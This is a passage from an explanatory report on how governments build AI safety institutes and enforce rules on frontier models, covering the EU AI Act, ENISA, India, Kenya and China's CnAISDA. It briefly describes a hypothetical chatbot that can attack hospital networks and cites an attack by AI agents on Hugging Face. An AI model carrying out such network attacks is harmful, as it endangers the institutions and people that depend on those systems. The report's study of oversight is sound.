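| Restrict or recall the model | No | No | Yes |
| Fine the provider for breaking the rules on models | No | No | Yes |

The researchers would first have to get the Commission to act. They could write to the AI Office, but the act sets no deadline for a reply. A French regulator could make a formal request if it needed help with its own duties, for example because it supervises AI products in hospitals. It could also report the chatbot, which the AI Office supervises, but only if it had good reasons to suspect that the company had broken the act. It would then have to receive an answer within four months. The scientific panel could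 issue an alert without such a suspicion if 31 experts found the evidence convincing.

The AI Office would probably talk to the company and request its risk assessments, then consult the AI Board and evaluate the model. The Inria researchers would be natural candidates to help because they already know how to produce the dangerous behaviour. If any of them were on the panel or a standing list, the Commission could appoint them without a new selection procedure.

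The next steps depend partly on what the company had already done. The act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not forbid every model that poses one, so a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. If the company had found the problem, reported it properly and built reasonable safeguards, the Commission might have no grounds for a fine or an emergency order, though it could still request stronger safeguards after its evaluation. If the company had never tested the model's ability to attack networks, it would be in a much weaker position.

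A company could comply with a restriction fairly easily if the model ran only on its own servers. A recall would achieve much less for an open-weight model, because the Commission cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

In the meantime, ANSSI could warn French hospitals and help them fix the weaknesses that the model exploits. It needs no power over the developer to do this, and in the first days this help might prevent more harm than the formal procedure.

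### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 several outlets reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The reports are based on a statement by a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, on 10 September. According to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, he confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and "is now testing it".

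The evidence for Astra is slightly weaker. In AFP's account, Regnier said only that ENISA had received access to OpenAI's latest models, including Astra. Benin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which drew on Reuters, reported that the agency had begun testing both models. ENISA does not appear to have published any results, so it is unclear what it tested the models for or how they performed.

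The EU had spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's models, but in the spring of 2026 it had no access to Mythos Preview, the earlier model that the British institute had tested. OpenAI offered the EU its GPT-5.5 model instead, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue*. The British institute had found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, so the EU could use it to get an idea of the threat. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that a lack of access to Mythos was no excuse for inaction.

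ENISA's tests look like part of its usual work of helping EU institutions and member states defend themselves against cyberattacks, not like an evaluation under the AI Act. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) describes them as part of an effort to improve the EU's own security. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and, in AFP's report, did not mention any legal power. A formal request would have come from the Commission and warned the company of possible fines.

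The act may still have helped. The Commission had gained the power to demand access to models more than a month before 10 September, which gave Anthropic an additional reason to agree. The timing could also be a coincidence, since the negotiations had begun much earlier.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, about three months before ENISA received it. The agency could use its tests to advise defenders, but they came too late to influence the original decision to release the model. In November ENISA was still studying how AI should affect its rating of the cyber threat to the EU, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Its current rating, "substantial", covers the two years to July 2026 and does not yet take AI into account.

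### Spain, Germany and other member states

Every member state must designate authorities to enforce the AI Act but need not create an AI safety institute, so governments have been able to decide on the two separately.

Spain started with enforcement. In August 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit and before the EU had agreed on the final AI Act, its government approved the statute of a supervisory agency based in A Coruña, AESIA (*Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*). The agency is older than the British AI Safety Institute, but its main purpose is to supervise how companies and public bodies use AI, not to test frontier models for research.

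Although Spain has a dedicated agency, AESIA, a bill the government presented in March 2025 divided enforcement between it and existing bodies, such as the data protection authority and the financial regulators. A bank's use of AI to judge loan applications, for example, raises questions that a financial regulator already knows well. But AESIA can develop expertise that the other authorities lack, and it gives companies a more obvious place to take questions than they have in France.

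AESIA could also take on some of the work of a safety institute, since a supervisor needs to understand the systems it examines. But developers may be less willing to give voluntary access to a body that can penalise them, and national supervisors such as AESIA, unlike the Commission, generally cannot demand access to models. France avoids this problem by keeping INESIA separate from its regulators, although INESIA then depends on the regulators to act on its findings.

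Germany chose an existing regulator for the main enforcement role, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which supervises telecommunications and energy networks. This choice did not settle whether Germany, which had no seat of its own in the international network, also needed an institute to test frontier models.

Under the AI Act, a German institute could not restrict a model or fine its provider, and some of its tests might duplicate those of the AI Office. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, could also do part of the work. But a national institute could train the outside experts the AI Office needs to carry out evaluations. The German government also has to protect its own networks and may not want to depend on the Commission or the British institute to learn what a new model can do.

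By July 2026 Germany had apparently decided to create an institute, since its agreement with France that month named a German AI Safety and Security Institute. It is less clear how far Germany had got in setting it up.

Other governments have mostly relied on existing bodies. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave the main roles to the country's digital government agency, AgID, and its cybersecurity agency, ACN. Ireland divided enforcement among many existing regulators and planned a central office to coordinate them. Smaller countries in particular may find it hard to justify their own institute, since they can ask the scientific panel for advice and the AI Office for information about a model.

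## 2025 and 2026: India's hub-and-spoke institute

India announced its AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, one day before France announced INESIA. Both governments wanted to use existing expertise. The IndiaAI Safety Institute does this through a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central office assigns work to universities, companies and other organisations. By October 2026 India had 13 safety projects, but the government had not yet formally constituted the institute or, apparently, appointed a director.

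### From debate to consultation

Indian experts discussed an institute months before the government proposed one. In June 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024) examined whether the country needed its own. In September, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, described two camps. Supporters thought an institute could supply testing skills the government lacked and stop richer countries from writing the global norms alone. Sceptics in industry and government feared "yet another bureaucracy for regulation", since several ministries already had their own views on AI rules. Some also suspected that India was considering an institute only because Western governments wanted one.

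Chaudhuri attributed much of the scepticism to a belief that existing institutes were essentially rule-making bodies. The belief was wrong, since the British and American institutes had no regulatory powers. Companies still had some reason to worry, because a government can later make an institute's voluntary standards binding.

Chaudhuri argued that India did not have to copy any existing model, or even call the new body an institute. He imagined a centre at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, with links to researchers and companies elsewhere. Technologists from Kenya or Germany could come to work on agriculture, water or health, using cheap computing power and open-source models adapted to local data. Regulation would remain with the ministries, which would have reassured industry. But the plan was closer to an innovation centre than a testing body, and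 Chaudhuri said little about who would check whether a model was safe.

That October, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent questions about the institute to companies including Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as industry associations, civil society groups and several of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), according to *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute* (Sanzgiri, 2024). The ministry asked what the institute should aim to do, how to organise it, how it could develop safety tools suited to India and which partners it should have, but not whether India needed an institute.

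Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) went well beyond what industry wanted. It proposed that every new AI tool have a safety committee with at least one outside member, and that no tool be deployed without its committee's approval. The foundation, a non-profit in New Delhi, also wanted civil society groups to hold at least 20% of the seats in the institute. Mohanty suggested that the institute take the milder role of supporting self-regulation by developing benchmarks and encouraging companies to use safety tools.

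In December Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked the government whether the institute would be an adviser and not a regulator. In his written answer, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the junior minister Jitin Prasada described the consultation and the government's other AI programmes but did not say yes or no, or say how the government would choose the institute's members.

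### The announcement of January 2025

The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute at a press event that was mostly about computing power and Indian AI models. According to the official release, Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the government had secured 18,693 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, after originally aiming for 10,000. Researchers and start-ups would be able to rent them for less than 100 rupees an hour after a 40% subsidy. Vaishnaw also invited proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many uses, and hoped to have one ready within six months.

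The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. It comes under "Safe and Trusted AI", one of the mission's seven pillars. This could make testing easier, because the mission could require developers to submit their models for evaluation in return for money and computing power. But it also makes the same programme responsible for both promoting Indian AI and checking it, so a critical report on a model the mission had funded would reflect badly on the mission itself.

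Vaishnaw said the institute would take a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into the technology. India already does this in finance, where institutions can share a person's data only with a digital token that records the person's consent. The method works best when a rule is precise enough to turn into code. It is less suited to questions that require testing, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

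### The call for partnerships

On 9 May 2025 the mission's executive body, IndiaAI, invited organisations to become the institute's partners. The deadline was 9 June, but IndiaAI extended it by a month.

#### Who could apply

The call was open to universities, research institutions, start-ups, companies, trusts and government agencies. Applicants had to show AI expertise and suitable infrastructure. Each could submit only one proposal, though IndiaAI encouraged joint applications with a clear division of work. Companies had to be legal entities under Indian law, which does not obviously exclude the Indian subsidiaries of foreign AI developers. The institute may therefore need rules to keep these subsidiaries from taking part in tests of their parent companies' models.

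#### What the partners do

Each partner is to set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" within its organisation. The central office assigns each cell tasks based on the partner's expertise and what it offered in its application, and can change them as needs arise. For example, it might ask a cell at a university in Chennai to write test questions in Tamil, and a cell at a medical college to judge a model's answers to patients.

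The institute's mandate gives the cells four kinds of work:

- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and methods of measurement;
- frameworks and guidelines for governing AI in India;
- training and public awareness;
- preparation for the next generation of AI systems.

Like Canada's research grants, the design gives the institute access to outside specialists, but someone at the centre has to make sure that the cells' results are comparable and that no two cells are working on the same problem.

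#### Who pays and who was selected

Applicants had to accept the terms of a government grant-in-aid, so public money is supposed to pay for at least some of the work. The call did not list an amount for each partner.

IndiaAI does not appear to have published a list of the partners it selected. It has named organisations that carry out projects under the Safe and Trusted pillar, but it chose the first of these in a separate competition before the institute existed.

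### The first projects

The mission had selected eight projects by December 2024, and the government later presented them alongside the institute. Several involve the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC).

| Partners | Subject |
|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in generative models |
| IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data to reduce bias |
| National Institute of Technology Raipur | Bias in healthcare systems |
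| Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security |
| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Privacy-preserving machine learning |
| IIIT Delhi, TEC | Nishpaksh, a tool for assessing fairness |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Track-LLM, for transparency and risk assessment of language models |

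The government's list gives little more than titles, but the basic techniques are well known.

#### Testing for bias

Nishpaksh is meant to assess whether an AI model is fair. The usual method is to compare a system's error rates between groups of people. Suppose a hospital's software screens 1,000 people who have a disease, of whom 900 describe their symptoms in Hindi and 100 in Santali, which has far fewer speakers. If the software detects the disease in 810 of the Hindi speakers and 60 of the Santali speakers, it misses 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, even though its overall detection rate of 87% may look acceptable.

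The tester also has to decide what counts as fair. If a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect system generally cannot have equal rates of missed cases, equal rates of false alarms and equally reliable alarms in both groups. No tool can determine which of these matters most. Indian testers may also need to compare castes, religions and regions, which foreign tests often leave out.

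ParakhAI takes a "participatory" approach to auditing, in which people affected by a system help decide what the auditors look for. Welfare applicants, for instance, may know that officials often spell their names in several ways, and could suggest testing whether the software treats each spelling as a different person.

IIT Roorkee's project aims to repair bias as well as find it. Its researchers plan to generate synthetic data (artificial records) that developers can add when a dataset has too few examples of some group. But a generator trained on the records of only a few Santali-speaking patients may merely produce many variations on those records.

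#### Machine unlearning

IIT Jodhpur is working on ways to remove the influence of particular data from a model after training. The most reliable method is to delete the data and train the model again, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Researchers can check the result against a smaller model trained without the data, or use new questions to try to extract the information that was meant to be removed.

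The technique could help a developer comply with a request to delete someone's personal data. It might also remove knowledge useful for making weapons, which makes this project the closest of the eight to the British institute's work.

#### Deepfakes

In the second competition, which was open when Vaishnaw announced the institute, the mission asked for tools to detect deepfakes, watermark AI-generated content and stress-test AI systems, as well as new ethical frameworks and methods for assessing risks. By October 2026, the total had risen from the original eight projects to 13, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026).

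Deepfake detectors are useful in India, where the government has ordered platforms to label AI-generated content and remove harmful fakes. They need local testing because a detector trained mostly on English speech may perform worse on a phone recording in Bengali, and its false alarms could lead a platform to remove genuine videos.

### The place in the governance guidelines

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee the ministry had set up in July 2025, made the institute's role clearer. MeitY released them on 5 November 2025, according to *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) by the law firm AZB & Partners. The guidelines settled O'Brien's question in practice by having the institute provide technical expertise on trust and safety, while the existing regulators for fields such as finance and telecoms keep the power to enforce the law.

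The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. It preferred to apply existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime, and to encourage companies to adopt voluntary measures. Under this plan the institute has several tasks:

- to carry out research and safety tests and develop draft standards;
- to help explain to companies, through guidance notes and model codes, how existing laws apply to AI;
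- to help work out, with the police and an expert committee, how reports of AI incidents can improve the protection of power grids, telecoms networks and nuclear plants.

The incident reports would come from a new national database. Companies could report problems confidentially and without fear of penalties, and officials would use the reports to build a risk framework based on harm that has occurred in India. According to QuestIP, a legal summary, the institute is also to deal with international AI safety networks.

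The plan also includes an AI Governance Group, which coordinates policy between ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which advises the group. MeitY set up both in April 2026, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), which calls the first the AI Governance and Economic Group. The institute existed on paper before either body but took shape after both, so it now has official bodies to advise.

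Industry's original fear has not entirely gone away. The committee expected that regulators might eventually make some voluntary measures mandatory, and the institute will have helped to write the standards behind them. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that on 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month on a techno-legal framework for regulating AI. Industry experts quoted in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) had just called for both voluntary and binding rules, so some of them now seem more willing to accept regulation than the sceptics of 2024.

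### Director, staff and money

The government advertised for a director in May 2026, sixteen months after announcing the institute. The vacancy notice, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), offered a contract position, with applications due by 2 June. The duties are those of someone founding an organisation, and include finalising the institute's "scope of work", setting up the partnerships, recruiting researchers and engineers, and overseeing evaluations and red teaming of AI systems used in India. There is no public sign that anyone had taken the job by November, or that the institute had its own permanent staff.

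Its budget is also hard to identify, but cannot be large. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) lists 20.46 crore rupees (about 205 million rupees, or roughly $2 million) for the whole Safe and Trusted pillar over five years. That is 0.2% of the mission's total budget, and a fifth of what the mission has set aside for overheads and contingencies.

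The mission as a whole has also spent slowly. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, puts actual spending in the first financial year at 19.24 crore rupees. The government then cut the second year's budget from 2,000 to 800 crore and allocated 1,000 crore for the third. The three years together come to less than a fifth of the five-year total. Slow spending elsewhere in the mission might leave money for the institute, but only if the government moves it between pillars.

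Computing power should be less of a problem. The mission had more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, and Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80% of them were unused. Even a small team at the institute could run many tests on the spare GPUs.

### The AI Impact Summit and after

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris meeting, in February 2026. In an interview at the time, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said the country had created "a dedicated mechanism" for safe AI by launching the institute in January 2025 (EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*). He also called for a global compact on AI that would include human oversight, transparency and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism.

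Other official statements were less consistent. A government briefing from the Press Information Bureau on 15 February listed the institute among the new bodies India was establishing. In March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working to build safety and trust. The vacancy notice came next, and in October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that more projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution". Most plausibly, the institute existed as a programme with funded projects, but not yet as an organisation.

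The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of any model, at the summit or since. Ayush reported that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". His criticism is worth taking seriously because his university runs one of the eight original projects. However, Chaudhuri wrote in a Hindustan Times opinion piece of 1 October, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, that work on Indian benchmarks was under way.

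Chaudhuri had become more impatient since his essay for Carnegie India. He now compared the institute's importance to that of India's Atomic Energy Commission and its space agency, and wanted a scientist of similar stature to lead it. He argued that no Indian body was dedicated to independently testing the models that companies release to Indian users, and that the armed forces could not rely on the seller's own tests of a system that might one day inform decisions about the use of force. He also argued that India took part in several of the forums where governments were discussing standards, but had little evidence of its own to present there.

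### Local harms and frontier risks

Modi described the focus on "local risks and societal realities" as the distinctive feature of India's approach. He mentioned deepfakes that target women, and threats to children and the elderly. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, had similarly recommended checking how hospitals, banks and other organisations use AI, and looking for harms specific to India's languages and cultures.

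This makes practical sense because these harms already affect people, and institutes in London or San Francisco have little reason to write tests in Marathi or look for caste bias. Indian universities have the necessary language skills and can do much of the work through the public versions of a model.

The objection is that the most serious risks may come from capabilities that have little to do with language or culture. A model that can take over a company's network threatens an Indian bank as much as a British one. A framework based on recorded harm is also likely to miss a danger until it causes a serious incident. Shrivastava himself cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons for stronger safeguards. Yet none of the original eight projects was designed to measure these capabilities.

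Defenders of the Indian approach can point out that the institute's remit includes frontier risks. The guidelines list loss of control and threats to national security among the main risks, and the director is supposed to oversee red teaming. With about $2 million over five years, India could not build anything like the British testing programme, so it makes sense to begin with work that other countries are unlikely to do. But this division of labour works only if the other countries share what they learn, and India is not a member of the network where their institutes meet.

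Testing in Indian languages overlaps with testing for dangerous capabilities. Indian testers are well placed to find out whether a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons also work in Marathi. Such a test measures only the safeguards, though. To find out whether the model can carry out a long cyberattack, the institute would need specialists and simulated networks.

Some people believe India could also do this kind of testing for the rest of the world. In Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*, Miailhe and Hodes, co-founders of a Paris-based advocacy group, compared the opportunity to India's success with generic medicines. Hodes thought tools for AI safety and security could be worth $300 billion to India by 2030, a fifth of his forecast for the whole AI market. This seems very optimistic, given that India's own institute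 is still looking for its first staff.

The institute could start more modestly by testing domestic models. In November 2026 MeitY unveiled three models that Indian companies had developed with the mission's support. The largest, EKA-1, is meant for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and supports more than 100 Indian and foreign languages. The institute could test EKA-1's coding abilities and its safeguards in Indian languages, and the mission is well placed to ask for access because it supported the model's development.

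## 2024 to 2026: Kenya, China and governments without an institute

Kenya is a founding member of the international network but has no AI safety institute. China does not belong to the network, but since February 2025 it has had a self-described counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), some of whose members test AI models.

### Kenya's envoy

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the network's launch in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. He works in the Office of the President rather than the ministry responsible for information technology, according to ECOSOC's UN biography *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025). President William Ruto appointed him in March 2024, eight months before the launch.

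This makes Kenya an exception, since the other members generally take part through a technical body. Thigo knew the subject, having joined the UN's advisory board on AI in 2023. But an envoy can negotiate and find Kenyan researchers for the network's work without having a team that can test a model.

No later announcement appears to have given the role to another body, although other offices deal with AI safety within Kenya. Kimaiyo (2026) reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that an official of the ICT Security Directorate represented the government at a September 2026 meeting in Kenya on the International AI Safety Report.

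### One line in the national strategy

Kenya's information ministry launched a national AI strategy on 27 March 2025, according to Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*. The strategy's main aim is to make Kenya Africa's leading centre for AI innovation. The plan for an institute is a single line in the governance section of the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025): "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The entry gives no host, date or budget.

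One related project is to write Kenyan safety and ethics standards, and another is to apply them through audits and technical regulations. These projects suggest that the institute would mostly help check products used in Kenya, though the strategy does not define its job.

The government was more precise about some of its other plans, such as building three data centres and an AI chip factory within five years. It will measure the success of the three safety projects by how many ethics and safety policies and regulations Kenya adopts, so it could meet this target without opening the institute.

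One of the strategy's priorities is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childbirth in local dialects. An institute could, for example, test whether the chatbot tells a woman who describes severe bleeding to go to hospital at once, and whether it does so equally reliably in each language. This test would mainly require midwives and native speakers.

The government could also give the job to an existing body, as Singapore did. The Kenya Bureau of Standards had a representative in the group that worked on the strategy, and audits against technical standards would resemble its normal work. There is no public sign that the government has chosen the bureau.

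### More progress on a regulator

Since the strategy appeared, Kenyan politicians have paid more attention to regulation and coordination than to the institute. Senator Karen Nyamu's AI bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026. The bill would create an independent AI Commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's digest, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026).

The commissioner's office would assess the risks of AI systems, audit them and do research, which overlaps with the work of a safety institute. But it could also inspect premises, demand information from companies and impose fines. If the bill passes, the government may decide it no longer needs a separate institute, or it may want one to do the commissioner's technical work.

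The bill's penalties would matter more to Kenyan companies than to the developers of frontier models. The maximum penalty for deploying a system in the highest risk category is a fine of five million shillings, two years in prison or both. Unlike the EU's fines on model providers, the fine does not depend on a company's turnover. A developer with no office in Kenya might also ignore a request for information.

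Kenya's information ministry has drafted a policy on AI and other emerging technologies. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists the bodies in the draft: a steering committee, a council established by law, a secretariat in the ministry and technical working groups. None is a safety institute, although one of them could take on some of an institute's tasks.

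On 30 June 2026 the cabinet set up its own committee on AI to coordinate the ministries. CIPIT welcomed this but warned that the government was developing several policies and laws at once and would have to keep them consistent. In September the draft AI policy still had to be approved by the ministry's leaders and put to public consultation. Almost two years after joining the network, Kenya apparently still had no law, host or staff for the institute described in its strategy.

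### Kenya's contribution

Kenya has contributed mostly through diplomacy. At the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, it led the countries that adopted the first global resolution linking AI governance with environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. Apart from the network's joint tests, Kenya does not appear to have published technical work on AI safety as a member.

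In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku presents this diplomacy as a model for the rest of Africa. Kenya was the first African country to appoint a technology envoy and is still the network's only African member. Other governments can appoint envoys too, but they will find it harder to join the network, which has not added a member since its launch.

The evidence on Kenya's domestic capacity is less favourable. Kenya scored 4.68 for government action in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, a score that the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* describes as particularly low. However, the score predates the national strategy and concerns responsible AI in general, so it is weak evidence of whether Kenyan researchers could test a model.

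### The Chinese association and its members

A few days before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, researchers came across the website of a Chinese association that claimed to represent the country in dialogue with institutes abroad. The summit's official list of side events called the association "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). It held its first event in Paris on 11 February, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

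The association joins eight existing organisations:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- four research institutes, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- two research bodies under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

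Tsinghua is the centre of the group, and the association uses the university's address and telephone number. Several of the experts behind the association work there, including Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Both have warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. CCID is a more surprising member because it has done little international work on AI policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that CCID may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry.

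During 2024, several Chinese groups apparently competed to become the national institute. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing among them. But the association's member list left out two new local institutes, one in Shanghai and one in Beijing. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute and works at the Institute of Automation, is nevertheless involved in the association.

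The association's name also reflects a compromise, with "safety" coming before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the order may be meant to suit each audience, since Chinese leaders want AI policy to give both aims equal weight. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security, like the French *sécurité*.

### Meetings instead of tests

In Paris the association presented six proposals for international cooperation. It wanted the UN to be the main place for governments to discuss AI governance, and the safety institutes to share good practice and discuss common risks. Scientists and governments would agree on "red lines" and set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The association also asked leading countries to help others build testing facilities. The proposals did not set a threshold or commit any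 Chinese developer to one.

The association's known activities since then have mostly been meetings. It met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. At the same conference a year later, it organised a closed-door discussion of how to evaluate frontier AI and protect critical infrastructure, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

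Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association tested models itself. In June 2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. But its members CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory have all evaluated AI models. Some of their tests, such as those that check whether a model gives advice on making dangerous chemicals, resemble British ones.

Other Chinese tests check for content that the government considers harmful to the country's image. A model could therefore score well on a Chinese safety test by avoiding political subjects and still help a user with a chemical weapon. Foreign institutes would need to see the questions and methods before relying on the scores. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the evaluations sometimes unclear. The association could help by publishing its members' methods in a common format, but it does not appear to have done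 so.

### Whether the association speaks for the state

MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* calls the association "semi-governmental". The newsletter AI Safety in China describes it as a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* says research institutions founded it jointly. DigiChina found no clear indication that the association was a government office.

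There is good evidence that the government supports the association. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had been "established with government support", and Singer and colleagues found such claims credible. Two members belong to the industry ministry, and the state supervises all eight members. They would probably not claim to represent China abroad if the government objected.

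But this support does not by itself give the association authority to speak for the government. Nobody has identified the department that approved it, although Singer and colleagues suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led an official Chinese delegation to the Paris summit, so the government did not need the association to speak for it there. The association can probably explain Chinese thinking and arrange technical contacts, but a foreign government should not assume that the association's promises bind Chinese ministries or companies.

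The uncertainty may suit the government, which can take credit for successful discussions without being responsible for everything the experts say. The uncertainty may also be temporary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international organisation, WAIO, will replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. WAIO had not fully replaced it by July 2026, when the association was still organising events.

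### China outside the network

China took part in the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits but not in the Seoul agreement on cooperation between institutes or the network that followed. Individual Chinese experts joined some meetings in San Francisco. DigiChina lists three possible reasons for China's absence: Chinese officials may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or China may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and not being invited.

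The association removed one obstacle by giving China an organisation to put forward, but China had still not joined by July 2026. Kenya, Australia and France had joined without an institute, so the lack of one could not have been enough to exclude China. Politics is a more likely explanation. The United States has placed BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and American politicians worry that joint research could improve China's military technology.

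Members can still work with Chinese organisations outside the network. Singapore has collaborated with BAAI on red teaming, and the British institute has contacted Chinese organisations. Such projects are easier to control than full membership because the partners can choose a subject that reveals little about dangerous capabilities.

### Working bodies and plans

Only some of the Kenyan and Chinese bodies are doing the work of a safety institute:

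| Body | Status | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI risk and safety institute | A project in the 2025 strategy | None |
| Kenya's AI Commissioner | Proposed in a 2026 bill | Would assess and audit AI systems |
| CnAISDA | Active since February 2025 | None of its own, but some members test models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Launched in September 2024 | Appears to evaluate Chinese models |

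The Beijing institute's work is closest to the British model, but it is a city institute rather than a national one. China's association has the national role but does no testing.

### Influence without a testing team

Kenya's experience suggests that a government can gain some influence without an institute. Through its seat in the network, Kenya can hear about new test methods early and raise African concerns among mostly rich countries. But Thigo was already on the UN's advisory board before Kenya joined the network, and Kenya's environmental resolution went through the UN, so the seat may have added to Kenya's reputation but was not the source of its influence.

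The Chinese association's influence is similarly hard to separate from that of its experts. In April 2025 the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues saw this as a sign that the experts might be influencing China's leaders. But Yao, Xue and Fu were well connected long before the association existed, and the leadership's first priority was still economic growth.

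Neither case shows that a title creates expertise. China's testers learned their skills at the association's member organisations, several of which were doing safety work before the association existed. Kenya can learn from joint tests, but it needs permanent staff to keep that knowledge and use it on systems such as the maternal health chatbot. Even two or three testers at an existing agency would probably add more to Kenya's expertise than another coordinating committee.

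## November 2024 to 2026: joint tests and the network's change of name

In a joint testing exercise, several members of the international network run or score the same tests and compare their methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published exercises by October 2026: a pilot on one model, a test of safeguards and cyber skills in several languages, and a test of AI agents. In the last two, the members cared more about learning how to test well than about the scores. In December 2025, the members removed the words "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name.

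### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot joint test, which the network presented at its launch in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but they show little about whether a model would help a criminal who writes in Swahili. The pilot's report names only the three leads, so it is unclear what "input" the other members gave.

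### Safeguards in ten languages

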